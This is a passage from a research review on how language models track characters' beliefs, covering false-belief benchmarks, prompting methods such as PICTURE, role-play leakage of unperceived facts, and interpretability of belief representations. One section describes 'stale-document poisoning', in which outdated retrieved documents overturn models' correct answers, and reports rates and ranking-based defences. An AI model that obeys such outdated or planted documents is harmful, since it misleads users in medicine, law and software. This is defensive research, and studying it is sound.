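In the Stroop test, people see a word such as "blue" printed in red ink and have to name the colour of the ink, which is difficult because they must suppress the word. Jeon and Lee compare filtering to rewriting the word as "red" before answering, which makes the answer correct but leaves nothing to suppress. Similarly, a model that deletes Tom's move has not inhibited that information, because it no longer needs to.

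This makes no difference to someone who only wants to know where Mina will look. Even GPT-3.5 was almost always right when people had filtered the stories, and a correct answer is just as useful when it was easy to reach. For that purpose, the better method is the one that makes fewer mistakes.

The difference does matter when the answer depends on the event that the filter removes. To predict that Mina will be surprised when she opens the drawer, a model must know both what she believes and that the keys are gone. Richard's case is similar, because he can only be unaware of something that Elena actually said. The difference also matters to researchers who want to know whether a model can set the true state aside, since a filtered story does not test this. Experiments that hide an object's new location from children have the same limitation.

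PICTURE does not show how a model sets the true state aside either. Jeon and Lee define inhibition purely by behavior, as answering correctly although the prompt contains events the character missed, and make no claim about what happens inside the model. Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation that produces them. For example, a lookup table can give the right products without multiplying. A model that has written "Mina does not know that Tom moved the keys" might be suppressing the keys' true location, the shelf, or it might be using the sentence as a label for what to skip, which would be another form of filtering.

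### Questions with less conflict

If PICTURE works by helping models set aside what a character missed, it should help less when the character missed nothing important. Jeon and Lee tested this with GPT-3.5 on two more benchmarks. OpenToM asks about locations and attitudes, and has multi-step questions, such as whether a character thinks an object has become easier to reach. ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The scores below are out of 100, and each row compares PICTURE with the best of the five other prompts that Jeon and Lee tested.

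| Question | Best other prompt | PICTURE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, location in general terms | 63.3 | 85.4 |
| OpenToM, exact location | 65.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenToM, multi-step question | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| OpenToM, attitude | 49.3 | 52.1 |
| ToMBench, intention | 63.8 | 65.9 |
| ToMBench, desire | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| ToMBench, non-literal communication | 74.8 | 77.1 |

The large gains are all on questions about locations, where the character's knowledge conflicts with the true state. Many of the attitude questions tell the model to assume that the character saw what happened, so the model has little knowledge of its own to set aside. The multi-step questions do involve such a conflict, but answering them takes more than knowing what the character missed.

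Jeon and Lee did not ask about photographs or notes. Asking what a camera does not know makes little sense, so researchers would have to prompt for the events that happened after it took the picture.

### Ullman's altered tasks

In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to familiar stories could make models fail. In one story, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted, which implies that she loves jam. Ullman then made the container transparent. The altered story works like a true-belief control, because Anna can see the ice cream. GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability to the answer that matched the label, which is the reverse of reality bias.

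Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which step the models were missing by spelling out one step at a time. They used 14 scenarios and collected 20 answers to each version from each model. The percentages of correct answers were:

| What the story spells out | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the container is transparent | 22 | 20 |
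| Anyone can see inside it | 19 | 20 |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 37 | 40 |
| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56 |
| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, attribute many of these errors to limited knowledge of the world, since a model that learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag. But explaining to GPT-4 that anyone could see inside made no difference. It had more trouble inferring that Anna would look at the container and recognise the ice cream.

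Pi and colleagues conclude that the models were doing more than matching patterns, because the repaired stories were no closer to the standard task than the stories the models had failed. They also point out that inferring recognition from looking is arguably part of understanding minds, so the added sentence supplies part of what the test is meant to measure. PICTURE relies on the same kind of help, but the model writes the sentence itself and says what the character does not know.

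### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, even if the prompt does not ask for one. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested whether such training makes models harder to mislead. The researchers wrote new versions of Ullman's alterations because newer models might have seen the originals in training. They scored the answers and explanations to 14 questions about seven stories. Claude earned 10 of the 14 points with its thinking turned on and seven with it turned off.

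In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Claude answered without reasoning first that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that training to reason mainly helps models find answers they can already reach, and does not give them a new ability.

With thinking turned on, Claude also stated, unprompted, what characters did not know. In a story about a saved seat, it noted that Ama had been in a rehearsal all morning and so could not have known that her friend had gone home sick. PICTURE is meant to elicit this kind of statement.

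Two of the seven stories were not fully solved by any model. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, where he should be able to see the flower, but every model answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they cannot picture the scene. But the story also states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader could reasonably take as a hint that he expects the flower to be on the chest.

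De Haan and colleagues also cite benchmark results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025. These include scores for o1 and o3-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, on reworded ToMi stories. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64 |
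| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37 | 67.8 |
| o1, high effort | 97 | 49 | 73 |

With more reasoning, o3-mini answered almost all false-belief questions correctly, but its average score did not improve. It no longer showed reality bias and instead tended to name the earlier location. More reasoning raised o1's average, entirely because it answered more true-belief questions correctly. FANToM gives a model credit only if it answers every question about a piece of information correctly. On this test, o1 scored 37.9% at high reasoning effort, GPT-4o scored 11.1%, and o3-mini scored no more than 1.9%.

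In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning models from the same families and found no consistent advantage for the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench but worse on ToMATO, a benchmark of conversations between role-playing models. Results were mixed on HiToM, which tests deeply nested beliefs. There, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest.

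Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning harms performance on complicated belief tasks. On HiToM, most of the wrong answers from DeepSeek's R1 were between 8,000 and 10,000 characters long. But Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 characters of English, so the limit may have cut off some of these answers. When they made the smaller of two Qwen3 models stop thinking after 1,500 tokens and answer, its HiToM score rose from 48% to 71%. This could be because long reasoning is harmful or because the model now answered before reaching the limit.

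The answer options also caused trouble, because reasoning models often searched the list for a plausible option and then looked for reasons to choose it. Removing the options raised R1's score from 55% to 69% but lowered that of the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning from 56% to 51%.

Plain chain-of-thought helped these newer non-reasoning models more than it had helped GPT-3.5. It raised DeepSeek-V3's score on HiToM from 66.5% to 72.3% and the larger Qwen3 model's from 52.5% to 64.7%. Gong and colleagues do not give separate scores for false and true beliefs, so these gains may not reflect a weaker reality bias.

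## Filtering outside the model

With SimToM and PICTURE, the model must infer what a character knows, and its mistakes carry over into the answer. In a computer game, the program already tracks who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, so it could withhold whatever a character didn't hear or understand. Many games and simulations instead give the model everything and rely on it to stay in character. In October 2026, Zhang tested how well this works and compared several remedies.

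### Scenes in pairs

In one scene, Qwen3.5-9B plays a volunteer called Mira Sen. The record includes a remark by Alex that a glove is in the church, labeled as something Mira could not hear. When a companion asks Mira what she has found out about the item and its location, the model replies, as Mira, that she heard Alex mention the glove in the church, "though he wasn't speaking to me directly". But when Zhang asked the model separately whether Mira had heard the remark, it correctly answered no.

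A model might name the church by luck, so each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says a broom is in the stairwell. A reply gains a point for naming the object or place from its own scene and loses a point for naming either one from the twin. Zhang averages these scores over both scenes and calls the result net use, measured in percentage points.

Suppose a model ignores the remark and guesses "the church" 30% of the time and "the stairwell" 10% of the time. It scores 30 − 10 = 20 points in the church scene and 10 − 30 = −20 points in the stairwell scene, so its net use is zero. A model that uses the remark changes its answer with the scene, as Qwen3.5-9B did when it had Mira mention the broom in the stairwell.

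Net use would also be zero if the model always refused to answer. Zhang therefore included controls, similar to true-belief controls, in which Mira can hear the remark and may repeat it. Permitted use is the percentage of replies in these controls that repeat the remark.

### What the characters gave away

In the first set of scenes, video game characters were present for speech in a language they did not know, or for English speech they could not hear. Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 66.7 points for the unknown language and 72.2 for the inaudible English. No model scored below 45 on either. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden fact.

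These two figures don't compare the two limits fairly, because the record explicitly labelled unheard speech but, for foreign speech, only listed the languages the character knew. When both had similar labels, models leaked unheard speech 27 points more often than foreign speech.

Most of the models could say what the characters could hear or understand. Ten of the 11 were right in at least 87% of scenes about whether the character understood the foreign speech, and nine were right that often about hearing. In the foreign-language scenes where a model answered correctly, net use was still 68.4 points. Some replies contradicted themselves: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

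The companion's question accounted for only part of the net use. Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the others had said, 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next.

A second set of scenes added actions the character could not see and private messages the character could not read. Net use averaged 60.7 points across the four kinds of content. Four of the models also chose where their character would search, and changing the place named in the hidden fact raised the share of choices for that place by 49 to 63 points. This task resembles the question about Mina, except that Mina is mistaken rather than uninformed.

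### Good behavior in one format

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked in the first set of scenes. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded one point, Claude Opus 5.5 reached at most 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 9. All five repeated permitted content about 99% of the time, so they did not avoid leaks by refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked more, reaching 26 points when the record listed only the character's languages and 36 when a label showed that the character had not understood.

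The input format strongly affected how often some models leaked unheard speech. Some open-weight models that leaked it in the first set rarely did so in the second, which presented the same kind of information differently. To find out why, Zhang took scenes from the second set and swapped in features of the first. Changing only the layout of the record raised Gemma-4-31B's net use from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on new scenes. Changing the character's description alone raised Qwen3.8-27B's net use from 9 to 68.

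Changing the layout, description, general instructions and question together raised leakage from 0 to 21 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below one point. Sonnet had already leaked in the first set, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one of the five more careful models to leak substantially after the change.

### Four remedies

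The simplest remedy was a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. In the first set of scenes, it lowered the open-weight models' net use by about 20 points, but net use had started at 82 and 87, so it remained high. Permitted use also fell, by nine points.

Letting the models think before replying did little in most cases. Across seven open-weight models, net use did not fall for foreign speech that the character could not understand, and GLM-4.7-Flash got worse, going from 63 points to 89. Net use of unheard speech fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B improved from 73 to 18. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the only proprietary model that Zhang tested with more reasoning, improved from 26 to 3.

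Another prompt had the model list what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from the list. This reduced net use by 65% on average and permitted use by only two points. Its success depended on the list's accuracy. Four models wrote accurate lists and then leaked almost nothing, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists for foreign speech. Six models often listed unheard speech as something the character had heard.

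The last remedy, which Zhang calls a character view, takes the decision away from the model. A program reads the access labels and passes on only what the character could perceive. Zhang compared this with self-filtering, in which the model edits the scene itself, using six models and 48 scenes. Each cell gives net use in points, followed by permitted use in per cent:

| Content | Whole record | Model's own filter | Program's view |
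|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, heard or not | 57.2 / 89.7 | 47.7 / 93.5 | 0.1 / 89.0 |
| Speech, understood or not | 31.0 / 91.5 | 2.0 / 62.9 | −0.1 / 87.8 |
| Action, seen or not | 45.7 / 79.3 | 22.2 / 81.5 | −0.1 / 80.5 |
| Message, received or not | 56.8 / 94.2 | 4.8 / 53.0 | 0.0 / 90.9 |

The models' own filters left in most of the speech that the character had not heard, but removed foreign speech that the character understood and messages that the character was allowed to read. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a remark to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character knew Japanese. Its rate of permitted use for such speech fell from 86% to zero.

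Across all 11 open-weight models, the program's view lowered average net use in the second set from 60.7 points to zero. This was almost guaranteed, because a model can hardly repeat a fact it never received. Permitted use did not fall, which is more informative because it means the program had not removed too much.

### Keeping what the character did notice

When a character perceives only part of an event, the program keeps that part. If Mira sees Alex hide something but cannot see what or where, the program gives the model a view in which Alex appears to put something away. For foreign speech or a private message, it keeps only the fact that somebody spoke in that language or sent a message. It leaves out speech that Mira cannot hear, because she would notice nothing.

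In four models that Zhang tested both ways, all of the characters' replies with the view mentioned the part of the event they could observe, but only 32% did when the program had deleted the event. That part can affect what a character does next. Suppose Mina glances back and sees Tom carrying something across the kitchen, but cannot tell that it is her keys. She might ask him about it or check the drawer. A filter that deletes the whole sentence about Tom removes her reason to do either, and one that keeps it reveals where the keys went.

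### Where the records come from

Zhang's scenes are short, follow templates and contain one hidden fact each. In a longer story, a character might infer a hidden fact from several details that the program correctly kept. The view also depends on accurate access labels. A game can generate these as it runs, but a novel or an archive of emails doesn't include them.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, built such labels for eight novels. A language model extracted facts and proposed which characters could know each one, and the researchers checked the results. GPT-5-mini then played the characters, who had to answer questions about facts they could know and decline the rest. The percentages of correct responses were:

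| Labels | Questions to answer | Questions to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by the researchers | 68.1 | 81.2 |
| Ignored | 55.0 | 49.8 |
| Randomised | 30.5 | 77.2 |

Random labels mostly made characters lose facts they should have had. So bad records can do a lot of damage that a test counting only leaks would miss. However, judgements about who could know each fact also determined which response counted as correct, so the experiment would not reveal mistakes in those judgements.

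A simpler approach is to filter by who was present. *MemRole* (2026) describes a role-playing system that draws a character's memories only from earlier scenes where the character was physically present. Presence alone would not be enough for Zhang's scenes, in which characters are often present for speech they do not understand. *MemRole* also has a language model summarise each scene from the character's perspective, which again risks a faulty filter.

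Zhang did not test photographs or notes, for which the program would have to record dates instead of who perceived what.

Filtering the input cannot remove what a model learned in training. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had models play 40 real and fictional characters and asked about things outside each character's time or world. When asked whether the character would know of these things, GPT-5.5 correctly said no 87% of the time, but when asked for specific facts about them, it declined only 45% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94% and 64%. The correct answer to the first kind of question was always no, so the 87% and 94% may overstate how well the models recognised the limits of a character's knowledge.

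### Knowing what Mary knows

The gap between stating a character's knowledge and using it also appears in ordinary stories. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would give 50% on each question. The percentages of correct answers for some of the models were:

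| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is far below chance, so the model was systematically judging Mary by what the reader knows. Rewording the question did not help. Gu and colleagues tried several versions on three models, and no model scored above 30% on any of them.

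GPT-5's results are more surprising because it does well when asked directly about a false belief. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it was given the story about Vicki's violin and put the chance of Vicki looking in the original container at about 100%, whether or not it had been told where the violin was. By this measure, it had less of a curse of knowledge than adults do.

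If models know what Mary knows but fail to use it, reminding them should help. Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer to the first question into the prompt for the other two. They also tried two chain-of-thought instructions, a general one and one that told the model to consider what each person was aware of, much as PICTURE does. Each cell gives the percentage correct for what she will do, then for whether it was reasonable:

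| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 49.5 / 15.3 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| General chain-of-thought | 62.8 / 39.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Reminder of its own answer | 82.8 / 42.2 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
| Chain-of-thought about awareness | 87.4 / 86.7 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| Reminder and chain-of-thought about awareness | 93.5 / 94.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

The reminder contains only what the model had already produced, so the gain suggests that the models often had the relevant fact but did not use it. But the reminder is also a hint that awareness matters, which the models may have failed to notice. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Reasoning without the hint, GPT-4o concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. With the hint, it noted that the neighbour did not know about the snake and would probably offer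 to help.

As in false-belief tests without controls, the main character never knows the hidden fact, so a model could answer the first question correctly every time by always saying no. Llama 3.2 1B scored 92% on that question, while the larger 3B version scored 62%, which looks more like a bias toward saying no than an understanding of what Mary knows. Similarly, a prompt that made models assume that characters never know the hidden fact would raise the other two scores. Adding stories in which Mary has seen the mould would reveal both biases.

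Zhang's study is stronger on this point because it includes cases in which the character did perceive the content. In the second set, four models judged whether the character had perceived something with 99% accuracy when the character had not and 97% when the character had. Three of them still averaged a net use of 69 points or more on the scenes they had judged correctly. At least for these models, misjudging what the character perceived cannot explain most of the leaking.

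Saxena and colleagues used *SimpleToM* to test whether models lack some ability needed to predict an action from a belief, or have it and fail to use it. Llama 3.1 8B was right about what characters knew 99% of the time but about what they would do only 29% of the time. A reminder raised its score on behavior to 63%. Showing the model one solved question about behavior from the same kind of scenario raised that score to 66%, but lowered its score on whether the behavior was reasonable from 26% to 14%. If the example had taught the model to take the character's point of view, both scores should have risen.

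Saxena and colleagues caution that such gains do not prove that the model already had all the necessary knowledge, and they tested only models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Their scores also differ from earlier ones, which recalls Zhang's format swaps. Llama 3.1 8B scored 26% in their test on whether the behavior was reasonable, whereas Gu and colleagues had measured 55%. A model's ability to apply what it knows about a character may therefore depend more on the prompt than on any fixed property of the model.

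## Pictures, past states and outdated documents in language models

SimToM, TimeToM and PICTURE have all improved some models' answers about what characters believe. No study appears to have tried filtering, timestamps or PICTURE-style prompts on stories about outdated photographs or signs. There is therefore only indirect evidence on whether the gains would carry over to the photograph of Mina's keys or the note on her table.

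Researchers have given photograph stories to language models for a different purpose, to find the units in a model that respond differently to stories about minds. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes a set of 10 false-belief and 10 false-photograph stories for this. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used the same approach, which comes from brain imaging, with 100 newly generated stories of each kind. The photograph stories serve as a baseline, so anything a model does in the same way for beliefs and photographs cancels out, and the comparison cannot reveal a mechanism that the two kinds of question share.

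### A slot and a router

Steele and colleagues, whose stories about painted cups showed that small models track beliefs unreliably, also studied how larger models keep a belief separate from the truth. They gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had them complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or simply "The cup is". The last prompt does not specify Anna's belief or reality, and models completed it with the true colour 75% to 100% of the time.

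For each word, a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Steele and colleagues searched for a small component of these activations that controls the answer. They copied that component from one text into the model's processing of another and left the rest unchanged. If copying the component from a text about a red cup changes the answer from "blue" to "red", the component must carry the colour.

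The search found a component, called the value slot, that holds the colour. A version of it found using questions about belief also changed answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect in the three main models. The slot therefore holds "blue" or "red" without indicating whether that colour is Anna's belief or the truth.

A separate component, the router, acts at the end of the question and selects which colour the model gives. To check that the router does not carry a colour itself, Steele and colleagues copied it from a text about a different object in a third colour. The model never answered with the third colour. A router copied from a text about a belief always changed the answer to "The cup is" from the true colour to the colour Anna believed the cup to be.

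The routers for belief and reality are largely separate, since each had at most 28% of the other's effect when the researchers swapped them. Models also use these routers in normal operation. When the researchers deleted the belief router from OLMo-2 7B's activations, the model's accuracy on questions about Anna fell from 96% to zero. Deleting a random component of the same size made almost no difference.

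### From beliefs to paintings and the past

Mina's photograph and her belief both differ from the true state, so a model might use the same router for both. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested this on contexts including paintings, beliefs, the past and hypothetical situations. In a typical text, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. They trained a component to control the answer in one context, then applied it unchanged to the others. For example, a component trained on how things would be "if things were different" also changed answers about what Alice believes and what colour something was yesterday.

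Random components of the same size changed 28% to 38% of answers, so the researchers corrected for this with a transfer index:

(effect in other contexts − random effect) / (effect in its own context − random effect)

If the three effects are 83%, 37% and 100%, the index is (83 − 37) / (100 − 37) = 0.73. A value of 0 means that the component does no better than a random one, and 1 means that it works as well in other contexts as in its own. These are the results, with the percentage of answers changed:

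| Model | Own context | Other contexts | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100 | 81–85 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 100 | 92 | 0.89 |
| Falcon3 3B | 100 | 79–84 | 0.71 |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of at least 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon3 only just reached it on average, and each fell slightly below it in at least one of three runs. However, further tests support a shared mechanism. A component trained on the past changed 81% to 90% of answers about the future, compared with about 30% for random components. A component trained on one sentence about a painting still worked when the wording changed to "shows", "depicts" or "according to".

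All three models have about 3 billion parameters, and Steele and colleagues found that models of this size often get belief questions wrong. The texts follow templates, and the answer is always one of four colours. In a version without colours, the difference between reality and a film looked similar in the activations whether the text was about hair, height or material. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the information controls the answer.

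Paintings were also the weakest case, and in all three models, components trained on them transferred less well than components trained on non-fictional contexts. A painting is the closest of these contexts to a photograph, but it isn't necessarily outdated, because the cup may never have been green. The "yesterday" context describes a past state but involves no picture. The photograph of Mina's keys is a picture of a past state.

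Models may use separate routers for combined contexts. Steele and colleagues tested somewhat larger models with sentences such as "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", which combines a belief with the past. These models reused the value slot, but the router for Alice's past belief had no effect on answers about her present belief, and vice versa. The researchers found the same pattern for a painting inside a belief. They did not settle whether models use different routers to choose between two contexts that both differ from reality, such as Mina's belief and the photograph.

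### Why a prompt's gain may not carry over

Even with a fully shared router, a model would still have to work out what a character believes or a picture shows when the text doesn't state it. The text in the transfer experiments states what Alice believes or what the painting shows. But the model has to infer Mina's belief from what she saw, and it needs to know when the photograph was taken to infer what it shows. SimToM and PICTURE help models identify what a character missed, which happens before the router can select anything. A prompt could therefore improve that step for Mina without improving it for the photograph.

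The belief experiments show that this step is separate. When Steele and colleagues changed which of two painters an observer had seen, the belief that models attributed to the observer changed in about 99% of cases. But when the text stated the observer's belief outright, adding a sentence about what the observer saw left the models' answer unchanged in at least 95% of cases.

Larger models also do better when a picture's contents are stated than when they must work them out. GPT-4.1 and other large models made no errors when Steele and colleagues gave them up to eight objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. When the models had to derive the painted colours of eight objects from a rule, the strongest were right 90% to 100% of the time, but Llama 8B was right only 31% of the time. Strong models should therefore have little trouble with a photograph if the story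 describes what it shows.

Transfer is more plausible when a model can identify what a character missed but still answers with the true state, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the experiments by Jung and colleagues. Such a model seems to have trouble selecting which state to report, so a prompt that helped it select Mina's belief might also help it select what the photograph shows. However, Steele and colleagues changed the router by editing activations, and nobody seems to have tested whether SimToM or PICTURE affects it.

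Changing what a model reports may not change how it uses the same information. In another experiment, a rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. One component always changed the colour Qwen reported but never changed its answer about who should get the object. In Falcon3, a similar component changed the recipient about half the time. So a model might still make predictions from the true state even after a prompt corrected its answer about what the photograph shows.

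### A document as somebody's opinion

Questions about documents offer more direct evidence, because researchers have tried to improve how models read a text by presenting it as a person's view. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied models that ignore a document and answer from what they learned in training. In one example, an altered article says that Bosco headlined the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show, but GPT-3.5 answers "Lady Gaga", the actual headliner.

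Their prompt puts the document in quotation marks after "Bob said" and asks who performed "in Bob's opinion". They reasoned that a model can answer a factual question from memory but needs Bob's words to answer a question about his opinion. They also tried adding "based on the given text" to the question, including an explicit instruction, and giving the model worked examples in which the document contradicts common knowledge.

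The main test used only questions that the model could answer correctly without a document. Zhou and colleagues then replaced the correct answer in each document with another name of the same type. The table shows how often models gave the memorised answer, as a percentage of all cases in which they gave either that answer or the one in the document:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
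| Document and question | 35.2 | 44.6 |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6 | 26.4 |
| Explicit instruction | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| Bob's opinion and instruction | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Bob's opinion, instruction and solved examples | 3.0 | 5.2 |

For GPT-3.5, asking for Bob's opinion lowered the figure by 24.2 points, and the phrase "based on the given text" lowered it by 18.6, so most of the gain does not depend on referring to a mind. Both prompts specify which source the question is about, much as keeping a child's eyes on the back of a photograph does. Adding solved examples to the ordinary prompt lowered the figure to 7%, which was lower than asking for Bob's opinion achieved.

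When the document was correct, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's answers contained the right name 92% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 91% with the "Bob's opinion" prompt, so the latter did little harm. It also raised the share of correct "I don't know" responses from 31% to 83% when the document did not contain the answer. It helped less when GPT-3.5 had to identify the relation between two people or things in a text, lowering the share of memorised answers only from 22.5% to 20.5%.

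These models are now old, and the prompt has had few direct tests since. *Know Or Not* (2025), a software library for evaluating models, includes a version of the prompt with an instruction to answer as someone who holds the opinions in the text. *Context-DPO* (2024) describes a method for training models to follow the text, and calls answers from memory "stubborn".

A model's memory can also be wrong. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, the document correctly names Elon Musk as Twitter's chief executive, but GPT-3.5 answers "Jack Dorsey" because its training data stopped before the change. The answer resembles reality bias, except that the model's memory is outdated rather than the document.

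### When the document is out of date

A model should not rely on an outdated document to answer a question about the present. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied this problem in systems that retrieve documents and give them to a model with the user's question. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a four-decade doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies. A model might know this and still describe the old doctrine as current law after reading an older document.

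Ahmed and colleagues counted an answer as "poisoned" only if the model had been right without the outdated document. When the models weren't told to trust the document, it overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's. Telling them to follow it raised these figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a newer model, also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

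This error is the reverse of reality bias. The user wants the current state, and the model gives the outdated one. Prompts like those of Zhou and colleagues would probably worsen this error, because they are designed to make the model follow the document. The remedy for a wrong answer therefore depends on whether the user wanted to know what the document says or what is true now.

Dates can solve the problem for Mina's photograph, but on their own they only slightly changed language models' answers in a test by Ahmed and colleagues. Using 50 of their cases, they showed the model the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the guidance was still valid on one date and outdated on the other. When the text also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter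 Llama model did so in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

The explicit statement makes the task much easier, though. A model given only the dates of a guideline (2015) and a question (2025) must rely on its training to determine whether the guideline has changed in between. Once the text gives the date of the change, the model only has to compare two dates and switch to the other of two possible answers. Ahmed and colleagues found that the parts of the models that made this comparison also helped compare other dates and judge whether values exceeded a threshold. The large models could evidently make such comparisons but often lacked the date they needed.

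The story about Mina includes that date, because it says that Tom moved the keys at ten. Retrieved documents often do not mention that anything has changed. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes test documents written as if they were current, so only the date shows that they are outdated. A retrieval system can also favor newer documents. Ahmed and colleagues reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points with a ranking method that used both dates and signs that a newer document had replaced an older one, but the method worked only when the dates were accurate.

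### Truth in the text and truth in the model

Filtering works for Mina because the model's only information about her keys comes from the story. Filtering cannot remove facts that a model learned in training, such as those that appeared in models' answers in the *CHARM* role-playing tests.

KaBLE is a benchmark of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief. In some of them, a user states a false belief and asks about it: "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true, but models often answer no because they learned in training that X is false. A filter would have nothing to delete, since the text contains only the user's belief and the truth about X is stored in the model.

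Models make this error more often when the belief is the user's than when it is someone else's. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), an early report on KaBLE, gives average scores of 54.4% for questions about the user's beliefs and 80.7% for questions about someone else's. In later results covering 24 models, described in Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. When the belief was attributed to someone else, as in "Mary believes that", their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs, compared with 15.5% for older models. This may partly explain why attributing a document to Bob helped.

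The wording of the question also affects accuracy. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim tested 10 open-weight models on KaBLE's questions about the user's beliefs, both with "believe" and with 17 other expressions in its place. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims. That reversal makes sense if they were checking facts, because the user is right to doubt a false claim.

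Nguyen and Salim then added instructions about fact-checking. These are the percentages of correct answers when the claim was false:

| The user's words | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
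| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

The models' written reasoning fits this pattern. In a sample of 9,000 responses, about 43% checked whether the claim was true, which was not the question. On false claims, these responses were correct 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others.

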